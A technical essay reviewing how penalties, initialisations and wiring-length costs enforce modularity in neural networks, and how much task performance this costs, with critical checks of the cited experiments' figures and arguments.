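# The trade-off between enforced modularity and task performance in neural networks

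## What is being traded, and how the cost is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common choice changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). Each connection between units has its own weight. A layer's width is the number of units in it, so connecting every unit in one layer of width 512 to every unit in another takes 512 × 512 weights.

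Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a single number that grows with the network's errors on a set of examples. For a network that classifies images, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average, over the examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A training algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight, moves them all a little, and repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers then compute the loss again on held-out examples, which were not used in training, because a network can memorise its training examples and still do badly on new ones.

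The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if one handles two tasks in separate groups of units and the other uses every unit for both. Ordinary training tends to produce the second kind. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) used a clustering algorithm to divide a layer of an ordinary image classifier into two groups. About 60% of the squared weight lay inside the groups, compared with 50% for a random division.

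A module is a group of units or weights that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network. People who want to understand networks would like to inspect them one module at a time, and people who worry about misuse would like to put a dangerous ability into one module and delete it. Training can enforce such a division, but the network may then have a higher loss or a lower accuracy than it would have reached without the division.

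### The penalised objective

The usual way to enforce modules is to add a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × modularity term

The modularity term is larger when the modules interact more. The researcher sets the penalty strength λ before training. At λ = 0, the network trains as usual. With a larger λ, the same reduction in interaction between modules can offset a larger increase in task loss.

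Golechha and colleagues use a particularly simple term. They assign the units on both sides of a layer to groups in advance and define clusterability, C, as the sum of squared weights within groups divided by the sum of all squared weights. A layer with no connections between groups has C = 1, and a layer with four equal groups and randomly placed weights has C of about 0.25. They subtract λC from the training loss, which is equivalent to adding λ(1 − C) because the two expressions differ only by a constant.

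How modular a network is has to be measured from its trained weights, because λ, the weight on the modularity term, depends on how that term is scaled. Multiplying the term by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the training run unchanged. Golechha and colleagues trained with λ = 40 and found their results stable across other values. The earlier *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used a penalty strength of 0.1 on a different term, so comparing the two values can't show which networks came out more modular.

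In the 2021 experiment, the same penalty strength, λ = 0.1, affected accuracy differently in pruned and unpruned networks. Filan and colleagues measured separation by the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, they divided the total weight of the connections leaving the group by the total weight of all connections attached to its units, then summed these fractions. With 12 groups, dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses a boundary. In small networks that classified shrunken images of handwritten digits, the penalty reduced that share from about 84% to 74%, and test accuracy went from 95.7% to 95.9%. In networks that also went through pruning, which deletes most of the weights, the penalty reduced the share from about 59% to 46%, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The unpruned networks showed no loss of accuracy, but about three quarters of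 their connection weight still ran between groups.

### Separate wiring and separate work

C and the n-cut describe structural separation, which means few or weak connections between modules. One can measure it from the weights without running the network. Modules are functionally separate when removing one harms its own task and leaves the other tasks intact. Ablation tests for this by switching off part of a trained network and seeing which abilities are lost. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes the reason for this test clear by distinguishing the claim that two functions rely on different machinery from the weaker claim that they activate different units.

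Moderately separate wiring does not guarantee that the parts of a network do separate work. Béna and Goodman (2021) tested this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, using a network made of two 100-unit sub-networks, each of which received an image of one digit. The network had to return one of the two digits if both were even or both odd, and the other digit if not, so the halves needed to exchange only a single bit. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible connections between the halves and expressed structural separation as Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p), which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for none. They also measured, in three ways, how far each half specialised in its own digit. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, which leaves fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction.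 At Q = 0.35, the halves could show little or no specialisation. This is one hand-built task, and the threshold surely depends on it.

Golechha and colleagues found the same gap in larger models. Their penalty separated the groups, but the groups specialised by task no more than arbitrary groups in an ordinary network did.

A network can also have functional modules without structural ones. In *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026), a special loss produced functional modules in a network that kept all its connections. The network used some of its weights to inhibit activity that leaked between modules, and cutting the connections between them improved performance further. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses a training rule that lets examples about biology update only a small set of reserved parameters in a language model. Setting those parameters to zero after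 training removes most of the model's knowledge of biology. The method doesn't penalize strong connections between the reserved parameters and the rest of the model.

Any reported performance loss needs to be labelled with the kind of separation that was enforced. Ablation results also need to be reported with task performance, since a module can pass a test of independence while doing its own task badly. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) argues for judging selectivity together with performance across all tasks. Its experiments showed more specialisation when tasks gained from each other than when gains on one task worsened performance on another.

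### Tracing the frontier

Training one network with a modularity penalty gives one pair of numbers, its measured modularity and its task loss. To measure the trade-off, researchers train networks with the penalty weight λ set to 0 and to a series of larger values, preferably from several random starting points each, and plot every pair. They then discard any point that is worse than another on both measures. The remaining points form the Pareto front, which shows the best task performance achieved at each measured level of modularity.

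The sweep has some theoretical support. *Efficient and Sparse Neural Networks by Pruning Weights* (2020) restates the standard result that any solution minimising a weighted sum of two objectives, with both weights positive, lies on the Pareto front. The guarantee is slightly weaker if λ = 0 is included. *Multiobjective Optimization of Non-Smooth PDE-Constrained Problems* (2023) classes the whole path of solutions as weakly optimal, meaning that no alternative beats any of them on both objectives at once. A network trained at λ = 0 can therefore have the lowest possible loss and still be less modular than another network with the same loss.

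However, a sweep over λ need not find the whole front. On a plot of task loss against the modularity term, the minimiser for a given λ is the point where a straight line of slope −λ, moved up from below, first touches the set of achievable pairs. If part of the front bulges upward, no such line first touches it there, and the solution jumps from one end of the bulge to the other as λ changes. Bieker, Gebken and Peitz (2020), in *On the Treatment of Optimization Problems with L1 Penalty Terms*, showed this in a network with only 25 weights that classified iris flowers. Their penalty was the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes weights to zero. Networks trained with a standard algorithm at many values of λ ended up in two clusters, one with nearly all weights at zero and one with rather large weights. At λ = 0.001, the starting point determined which cluster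 a network ended up in. No run ended between the clusters, although the researchers found good solutions there with a method that follows the front step by step. A sudden collapse in accuracy as λ rises may therefore be a result of the sweep, and there may be moderately modular networks with moderate losses that the sweep missed.

One way round the problem is to fix the amount of separation and minimise the task loss under that constraint. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by fixing the number of nonzero weights, and find that wider sparse models have better trade-off frontiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that such training takes substantially more compute.

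Modularity can also be controlled by something other than a penalty. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) adds random noise to each unit's output, with more noise for more active units. The paper varies the strength of the noise in a small network with three hidden layers of 32 units, trained on four unrelated functions of four inputs. The test loss and the measured modularity rose together.

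### Three ways to state the cost

The simplest measure is the extra loss at equal training, which is the loss with the penalty minus the loss without it, for the same network, data and number of training steps. Every experiment can report this difference, but it is hard to interpret. As Shilov and colleagues point out, going from a loss of 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2, so making up a difference of 0.05 can take a trivial amount of both at a high loss and a large amount at a low one.

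A second measure expresses the difference as compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Shilov and colleagues trained four ordinary models, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia and fitted a curve of the form loss = α × F^(−β), where F is the compute and α and β are constants. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the loss of their separable one. It would have needed 5% less than the separable model used for general knowledge, and 38% less for subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry. Part of that 38% is not due to the training rule, because a model trained without the biology articles already had a 7% penalty on these neighbouring subjects.

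These percentages understate the extra compute needed. If ordinary training reaches a given loss with 62% of the compute, the separable model needs about 1.6 times the compute (1/0.62) to catch up with the ordinary one, provided that its loss falls along a curve of the same shape. If the separable model's loss instead levels off at a higher value, no amount of compute will close the gap.

The trade-off can also be measured in width, as the number of extra units per layer the separated network needs to match the ordinary network's loss. It matters whether the number of weights may grow too. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020) isolated the effect of width by widening a standard image network while holding randomly chosen weights at zero, so that the number of remaining weights stayed at 11.7 million. Accuracy on the ImageNet collection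 of photographs rose from 68.03% at width 64 to 70.66% at width 181, then slipped to 70.53% at width 256. A fully connected version of width 181, with 90.7 million weights, reached 70.91%, so most of the gain at that width came from width alone. Extra width might therefore offset some of the performance lost to modularity, but the zeros in these networks were scattered at random. Zeros arranged to separate modules may do more damage.

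### When separation can be free

For a fixed network and a fixed set of training examples, a short argument settles the direction of the trade. Write L for the task loss and M for the modularity term, with M large when modules interact. Take two penalty strengths, 0 ≤ λ₁ < λ₂. Suppose that training is perfect, so that it finds weights with the lowest possible total loss at each strength, and call the resulting values L₁, M₁ and L₂, M₂. Neither solution can beat the other at the other's own penalty strength, so

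L₁ + λ₁M₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁M₂

L₂ + λ₂M₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂M₁

Adding the two lines cancels the task losses, and the remaining terms rearrange to (λ₂ − λ₁)(M₂ − M₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, M₂ cannot exceed M₁, so a stronger penalty never yields a larger modularity term. The first line then gives L₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁(M₂ − M₁) ≤ L₂, so the training task loss cannot fall as λ rises.

When λ₁ is zero, the penalised network can match the ordinary one on training loss only if some setting of the weights gives a separated solution as good as the best mixed one. This is plausible in the task of Qian and colleagues, where each output depends on a single input, so four separate channels would be enough. A network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later, and there are vastly more ways to do that, which is why ordinary training ends up with a mixture. In this task, a weak push towards separation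 might not raise the training loss at all.

Qian and colleagues attribute the rise in loss in their sweep to noise that disturbs training. Another reason to expect a rise is that their noise acts like a penalty on each unit's activity multiplied by its squared outgoing weights, and this penalty remains even when the network is perfectly separated. The L1 norm also penalizes a perfectly separated network unless all its weights are zero. By contrast, the quantity 1 − C vanishes once no connections between groups remain, however large the weights within groups are. With noise or an L1 norm, part of the measured increase in loss comes from reducing weights and activity more than separation requires.

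The proof covers only training loss, so a penalty may still improve held-out loss. Penalties often discourage memorisation, and in the iris network of Bieker and colleagues, the solutions with smaller weights generalised better to new examples. The proof also assumes perfect training, which is not achieved in practice. A penalty can happen to lead the algorithm to a better solution than it would have found otherwise. This seems to have happened in the unpruned digit networks of Filan and colleagues, where accuracy rose on the training examples too, from 95.5% to 96.1%, so better generalisation cannot be the only explanation. This evidence is only suggestive, because accuracy and loss are different quantities. Imperfect training can also exaggerate the cost, when a good separated solution exists but the algorithm doesn't find it.

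In a network of fixed size, there are no other ways to separate modules without reducing task performance. A wider network may offer more, because it has solutions that the narrower one lacks.

### What width can buy: two illustrations

Both examples below use invented numbers. A layer that connects 512 units to 512 units has 262,144 weights. If it is split into four equal modules with no connections between them, each module has a block of 128 × 128 weights, and the four together have 65,536, a quarter of the original number. Doubling the layer's width to 1,024 units makes each block 256 × 256 and brings the total back to 262,144. In general, splitting a layer into k equal modules divides its number of weights by k, and widening it by a factor of √k restores the original number.

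Doubling the width of a layer split into four blocks restores its original number of weights, but not its capacity to represent features. Golechha and colleagues estimate this capacity by counting how many nearly perpendicular directions a layer has room for, which limits how many features it can represent without confusing them. That number grows exponentially with width. If it grows as e^(cn) for n units and some constant c, the uncut 512-unit layer has room for about e^(512c) directions, while the four 256-unit blocks together have room for only about 4 × e^(256c). Whether this reduces performance depends on whether the task needs that many features, which the count does not measure.

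For the other example, suppose that two tasks need 60 features each, 40 of them common to both, and that each feature takes up one unit. (This is a simplification, because real networks often squeeze several features into one unit.) A network that shares the common features needs 40 + 20 + 20 = 80 units. A network with one module per task needs 120, because it must build the common features twice. That is 50% more units but only 12.5% more weights, since an 80 × 80 layer has 6,400 weights and two 60 × 60 blocks have 7,200 in total. The duplication grows with the number of tasks. If ten tasks all share the same 40 features, the shared network needs 240 units and the modular one needs 600.

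Widening the network makes room for duplicate features, but it doesn't make up for the smaller amount of data each copy is trained on. If each of two tasks has 10,000 training examples, a shared feature is trained on 20,000, while each copy in the separated network is trained on 10,000, however wide the modules are. When examples are plentiful, the network will learn both copies well and the difference hardly matters. When they are scarce, each task loses cross-task transfer, the gain on one task from having learned another. Separation may also remove interference, the harm that learning one task does to another, if the two tasks need slightly different versions of the shared feature. The only way to tell which effect is larger is to measure transfer between the actual tasks.

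## Penalties on connections between groups of neurons

The most direct way to separate modules is to penalise the weights between them. This requires a score for how well a network divides into groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) took such a score from graph clustering, which looks for tightly linked groups in any network. It found that training and pruning made small image classifiers more modular than random networks. A year later, Filan and colleagues turned the score into a training penalty.

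### The normalised cut and the graph Laplacian

Filan and colleagues treat a neural network as a graph, in which each unit is a point and each connection is a line between two points. The strength of the line between units i and j, written A_ij, is the absolute value of the weight. A unit's degree, d_i, is the total strength of its lines, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees. Write W(X, rest) for the total strength of the lines that leave group X. In this notation, the n-cut of a division into k groups is

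n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

The n-cut is zero when no connections run between groups. Dividing by volume keeps tiny groups from scoring low just because they have few connections overall. Even so, some networks that Filan and colleagues trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of units had separated from the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks.

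Training can't minimise the n-cut directly. Finding the best division is intractable for large graphs, and the score jumps when a unit changes group, so it gives the training algorithm no direction for adjusting the weights. Filan and colleagues therefore penalised a related quantity that changes smoothly.

The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where A holds the line strengths and D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalised version is D⁻¹L. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero. To see what the second-smallest, μ₂, measures, give each unit i a number u_i. Then μ₂ is the lowest value that the ratio

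Σ A_ij (u_i − u_j)² / Σ d_i u_i²

can take when the average of the numbers, weighted by degree, is zero. (The upper sum counts each line once.) The ratio is low when strongly connected units have similar numbers.

Suppose the network is split into two groups, X and Y, with every unit in X given the number 1/vol(X) and every unit in Y the number −1/vol(Y). Lines inside a group add nothing to the upper sum, because the numbers at their ends are equal. Each line between the groups adds its strength times (1/vol(X) + 1/vol(Y))². The lower sum is 1/vol(X) + 1/vol(Y), so the ratio is W(X, Y) × (1/vol(X) + 1/vol(Y)), which is the n-cut. Therefore, no division into two groups can have an n-cut below μ₂.

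The penalty depends on the converse, that if μ₂ is small, some division into two groups has a small cut. This follows from the Cheeger inequalities, and an extension of them links the k-th eigenvalue to divisions into k groups. Lowering the first few eigenvalues therefore makes the network easier to divide, and the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand which units belong together.

In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which change negative sums to zero, multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number can lower the n-cut without changing the network's outputs. Filan and colleagues closed this loophole by rescaling each hidden unit's incoming weights to a fixed overall size after every training step.

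### What the eigenvalue penalty cost

They tested the penalty on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the images shrunk from 28 × 28 pixels to 7 × 7. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers kept the networks small because computing eigenvalues was slow, but found just before publication that a coding problem had caused most of the delay. They trained ten networks without the penalty and ten with a penalty of strength 0.1 on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, and measured all twenty before and after pruning.

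They also compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled at random within each layer. A shuffled copy has the same weights in different places, so a network whose weights form modules should have a lower n-cut than its copies.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, no penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.5% | 95.7% |
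| Unpruned, penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| Pruned, no penalty | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Pruned, penalty | 5.51 | 6.31 | 88.8% | 89.6% |

The unpruned networks appeared to become more modular without losing performance, but comparing them with their shuffled copies casts doubt on this. With the penalty, these networks had a higher n-cut than their own shuffled copies, and only one in ten had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its copies. The arrangement of the weights was therefore, if anything, less modular than chance. The penalty must have lowered the score mostly by changing the sizes of the weights, for instance by making a few large and the rest small, which makes a network easier to cut wherever the large weights are.

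In the pruned networks, the penalty improved the arrangement. Seven out of ten networks scored better than every shuffled copy, compared with four out of ten without the penalty. Errors on test images rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, an increase of more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as small. Training accuracy fell by about as much as test accuracy, so the networks had become worse at fitting even the digits they were trained on.

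I suspect that size explains much of this.

The networks had only 11,968 weights, and pruning left about 1,200. Pruning alone lowered their test accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. In wider networks, with four hidden layers of 256 units and full-size digits, test accuracy was 98.0% before pruning and 98.4% after. Filan and colleagues didn't try the penalty on the wider networks, so their experiment can't show how its effect on accuracy changes with width.

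### Starting from separated weights

They did try a method that needs less computation on the wider networks. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and those between units with the same tag by 4.6. This leaves the average size of the weights unchanged but raises the share of total weight size inside the groups from about 10% to 46%. They then trained the networks as usual, with no penalty.

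After pruning, the n-cut on MNIST was 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks that started normally, and test accuracy was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the n-cut was 6.27 instead of 8.69, and accuracy was 89.3% instead of 89.4%. Every network had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies.

This is much better evidence than the unpruned networks provide that neurons can be separated into groups without losing accuracy. The n-cut on MNIST is close to the 5.51 of the penalised, pruned networks, but accuracy fell by only 0.1 points instead of 3.8. The comparison is imperfect because the networks were also wider and the images larger. A plausible explanation is that many settings of the weights classify the digits equally well, and the starting point steers training towards the more modular ones. Nothing rewards separation after that, so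 there is no pressure to give up accuracy for it. But about half the connection weight still crossed between groups, and Filan and colleagues chose the factor of 0.6 to balance performance against modularity, which suggests that stronger settings did worse.

Neither method worked in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Here the researchers treated each channel, the output of one filter, as a unit. They used a milder factor of 0.8 at the start, and the n-cut of small networks on MNIST fell only from 10.69 to 10.53. After pruning, these networks were no more modular than their shuffled copies. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was also no more modular than its shuffled copies, with or without pruning. Accuracy didn't suffer in any of these cases, but there was hardly any separation that could have reduced it.

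### What a high clusterability means

Golechha and colleagues base their penalty on C rather than on eigenvalues. C is the share of a layer's total squared weight that is on connections within the preset groups.

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) presented an early version of the penalty in a workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*. This version used the plain weights, so positive and negative weights could cancel. Squaring the weights removes that problem. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used four equal groups of neighbouring units in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, the first version of their paper on cross-cluster modularity. They had also tried choosing the groups with a clustering algorithm, which gave a slightly better start but made no difference by the end of training.

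Squaring also makes a layer look more separated than the n-cut would. In a layer that connects 64 units to 64 units in four groups, each unit receives 16 connections from its own group and 48 from the others. If every weight inside a group has size 1 and every weight between groups has size 0.1, C is 0.97, yet connections from other groups make up 23% of the total absolute weight reaching each unit (4.8 of 20.8). C is a fair measure of separation when the signals on those connections vary independently, because their effects largely cancel, but when the signals rise and fall together, their combined influence can be much larger than the 3% that C implies.

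The rescaling loophole is larger for C than for the n-cut. Suppose that all weights in the same 64 × 64 layer have size 1, so that C is 0.25. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all of a sending unit's outgoing weights by 100 and dividing its incoming weights by 100 leaves every output unchanged. So does multiplying all the incoming weights of a receiving unit in the same group by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100. Doing both makes the weight that joins the two units 10,000 times larger and raises C to 0.99. Training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights, but smaller changes of the same kind could raise C without separating the groups, and the formula does nothing to prevent them.

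### Modular addition and the small image network

The clearest success was on modular addition, where a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It solved the task completely, including on pairs held out from training, and C reached its maximum in every part of the network they penalised.

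The task may be unusually easy to split. Networks that learn it tend to represent each number as a set of waves of different frequencies, do the addition separately for each frequency, and sum the results at the end. The modular network represented the numbers with nearly the same frequency pattern as an ordinary network. Different modules could handle different frequencies without exchanging information. And since there is only one task, modularity cannot reduce transfer between tasks.

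The image results are weaker evidence. The 2024 paper reports a C of 0.99 with performance similar to the original's on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the 2025 paper describes the CIFAR-10 network as more than 95% accurate on every class. That figure is almost certainly accuracy on training images, since Filan and colleagues' much larger networks reached only 86–91% on held-out CIFAR-10 images. If so, it can't show whether separation made the network worse on new images.

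The penalty also applied to only about 1% of the network's 271,424 weights. The penalised layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, of which 1,024 connect units within the same group and 3,072 connect units in different groups. The penalty pushes the 3,072 towards zero. Golechha and colleagues give the number of weights involved as 1,024, but that is the number within groups, which the penalty leaves in place. About 97% of the network's weights are in an earlier layer that connects every image feature to every unit, so each module can receive information about the whole image.

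Separating a layer between two unrestricted ones may reduce performance by almost nothing. Without ReLUs, each layer would only multiply its input by a matrix. Any square matrix W can be written as U × S × V, where U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections) and S is zero except on its diagonal. The neighbouring layers could absorb U and V, leaving S in the middle. S has a C of 1 for any division of the units into matching groups, and the network would compute exactly what it did before. Qian and colleagues use the same symmetry to explain why an ordinary penalty on squared weights doesn't discourage mixing, since rotating the signals leaves the sum of squares unchanged. ReLUs prevent the neighbouring layers from absorbing the rotations exactly, but those layers can still do much of the mixing. A high C in one layer therefore doesn't show that the network as a whole handles different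 classes separately.

The penalty made circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues removed connections one after another as long as the network could still recognise a given class, and counted what remained. On CIFAR-10, the circuits of ordinary networks had on average 61% more parameters than those of penalised networks, ranging from 33% to 90% across the ten classes. On MNIST, the differences ranged from 8% to 68% and averaged about 38%. Part of the reduction may be automatic, since the penalty had already removed up to 3,072 connections that a circuit might otherwise have used.

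### How much expressivity a block structure gives up

A network limited to connections within groups can represent fewer functions than one that can use all connections. Golechha and colleagues give two arguments that this reduction is exponential, but neither is sound as stated.

One argument is based on the number of regions into which a ReLU network divides its possible inputs. Within each region, every unit stays either on or off, and the network's output is a linear function of its input. With n units there are at most 2^n on–off patterns. When a layer is split into modules, the numbers of patterns in the modules should be multiplied, because any pattern in one module can occur with any pattern in another, but the paper adds them. Two four-unit modules have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns each, so together they have 16 × 16 = 256, the same as eight undivided units (2⁸), whereas adding gives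 32.

Separating units into modules reduces the number of regions they can make, but the reduction is smaller when the count accounts for how many inputs each unit can use. Eight units with adjustable thresholds and access to four inputs can divide the input space into at most 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163 regions. If the same units form two modules, each with four units and two inputs, each module can make at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. Together the modules can make at most 11 × 11 = 121, about a quarter fewer. The modules' counts multiply, so adding them to get 22 would greatly overstate the loss.

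The other argument is based on how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a layer. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that m points fit into n dimensions with the distances between them distorted by at most ε if n is greater than 8 ln(m)/ε², so there is guaranteed room for about e^(ε²n/8) points. The paper again adds up the modules' counts, which is right only if every feature stays within one module. If a feature can combine directions from different modules, the counts multiply and the total matches that of an undivided layer.

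The lemma also gives a minimum, which is weak at this scale. With ε = 0.5 and n = 64, it guarantees only about 7 directions (e²), but 64 dimensions can hold 64 exactly perpendicular ones. A fall in this minimum therefore doesn't prove that the true capacity fell.

The sums are useful for describing how much a person would have to search to understand each module on its own, but they greatly overestimate how much ability the network loses. That loss depends on whether the task requires one module to use another's signals, and on whether neighbouring layers can supply them.

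### Language models

Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned language models, including GPT-2 small, by training them further with the penalty added. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's representation separately using an input matrix and an output matrix. For each of these matrices on its own, the researchers raised C until it stopped improving or performance began to suffer, and recorded the highest value reached.

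In every layer but the first, the input matrix reached a higher C than the output matrix, so the output matrices in the other 11 layers stopped short of complete separation. Because they could have stopped for either of two reasons, the result doesn't show which of them reached a real limit on performance. Testing one matrix at a time also doesn't show how separating all the matrices together would affect performance, since the rest of the model would then have less freedom to compensate. Another run penalised all 12 input matrices at once, but left the attention parts free to carry information between groups.

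The penalty was just as effective at raising C in Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, C had risen from 0.60 to 0.98 with two groups, from 0.24 to 0.97 with four and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. The paper lists no losses next to these values, so they don't show how the penalty affected the model's performance.

The largest model was a version of Gemma, an open model from Google, with about a billion parameters. The modular Gemma did worse than the ordinary one on chemistry questions. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that circuits became smaller "without a decrease in overall performance". That conclusion fits the results for modular addition, and perhaps those for the small image networks. In the GPT-2 test, performance held up partly because the procedure stops when performance begins to fall. The 2024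 paper predicted, more cautiously, that the trade-off between modularity and performance would become challenging with harder tasks and larger models.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tested the penalty on a harder image task and found that it reduced accuracy. They used the same general design as the CIFAR-10 network, but with hidden layers of 512 units instead of 64, and trained it to classify ImageNet photographs into 100 classes. The eightfold increase in width did not prevent the loss of accuracy, although the task was also harder. They used the penalty as the baseline for a rival method, so they had less reason to look for its best settings.

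### Separate weights without separate jobs

In the later version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues found that arbitrary groups of units in an ordinary network were just as specialised as their modules. The early papers had presented the modules as specialists. When one module in the CIFAR-10 network was switched off, the network could no longer recognise deer, and that module alone was enough to recognise them. Other modules seemed to specialise in ships and trucks. But any division of 64 units into four groups will leave some classes more dependent on one group than on the others.

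The GPT-2 results support the same conclusion. Golechha and colleagues took examples that the whole model got right and tested each of its four modules with the other three switched off. About 30% of the examples needed more than one group of neurons in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. The modules can therefore work independently, but for many of the remaining examples any of three modules was enough, so the modules hadn't divided that work between them. Some of these examples may hardly need the modules at all, since the attention parts of the model stay switched on throughout.

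Theory offers a reason for the failure. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) finds that a module fails to specialise if it receives any information from outside its own part of the task. In the CIFAR-10 network, the layer before the modules sends every module information about the whole task. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that separate wiring leads to separate functions only if the paths that signals take over several steps do not cross the boundaries between modules. Small leaks add up along a path. If 97% of the squared weight stayed inside the groups at each of 12 successive layers, and the leaks were spread evenly, only about 69% of the paths, weighted in the same way, would stay inside one group throughout.

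The boundaries between groups may be in the wrong place. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* points out that individual units in most transformer-based models respond to combinations of features. A functional module in such a network may be a pattern of activity across many units, and a penalty based on fixed groups of units could discourage connections within that module.

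Rossigneux and Haroun's own method separates modules by their activity rather than by penalizing the weights. For each image, it keeps only the most active module in a layer and sets the others to zero. One added loss term rewards the network for concentrating each image's activity in one module, and another rewards it for using all modules about equally across images. Without the second term, the network could use the same module for every image, which would leave the layer with only a fraction of its capacity. Neither term uses the class labels.

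Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the ordinary network's, and classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. All modules shared the convolutional layers and the final classifier, so the classes could still share what those layers had learned. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with all modules active, then kept only the most active one. Its modules also specialised, but they depended on one another and could not perform the task alone.

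## Penalties on wiring length

A penalty on wiring length needs no preset groups. It increases with the length of each connection, so it favours placing units that exchange many signals close together. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this by evolving networks of at most 14 hidden units through random mutation and selection. The networks received an eight-pixel image and had to decide whether its left and right halves both contained a certain kind of pattern. After 25,000 generations of selection for correct answers alone, the median network was right 98% of the time and had a Q of 0.18. Q is the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance. When selection also favoured short connections, the median network made no errors and Q was 0.42. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.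 Perfect networks existed at every level of modularity, so the penalty helped by making them easier to find, perhaps because there were fewer connections to get right. Clune and colleagues accept the common view that the best non-modular design usually outperforms the best modular one.

Reducing wiring cost doesn't always make evolved networks more modular. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), the networks that best predicted a chaotic system all had roughly the same modularity, and evolution reduced their wiring cost within that narrow range.

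### Brain-inspired modular training

*Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which penalizes wiring length during training. This is one kind of locality penalty; another kind penalizes differences between neighbouring units.

The method first places the units of each layer at equal intervals along a line of length A, with each layer a distance y above the previous one. The length d of a connection is the sideways distance between its ends plus y. In the experiments on formulas, A was 2 and y was 0.1, so lengths ranged from 0.1 for a connection straight up to 2.1 for one between opposite ends of adjacent layers. The penalty on a weight of a given size was therefore 21 times as large on the longest connection as on the shortest.

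The training objective is

total loss = task loss + λ × (Σ d × |weight| + y × Σ |bias|)

where a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input. If A is zero, all connections have the same length and the penalty is an ordinary L1 norm. With a larger A, the penalty still pushes weights to zero, but it pushes hardest on the long connections. Like the L1 norm, it still charges for the connections inside completely separate modules, so some of the loss it causes can come from shrinking useful weights.

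Gradient training alone often gets stuck in solutions with long connections. If a unit at the left end of a layer has strong connections to units at the right end of the next, training can shorten them only by weakening a working part of the network while building a copy of it elsewhere. The method avoids this by swapping units. Every 200 steps, it ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. It then swaps each of the highest-ranked units (six per layer for the formulas, 30 for most other tasks) with the unit in the same layer that reduces the wiring penalty most, if any swap reduces it. The units keep their weights when they move, so the network's outputs don't change.

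Béna and Goodman note in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that in two earlier studies of networks laid out in space, modules emerged only when the connection cost was combined with another technique.

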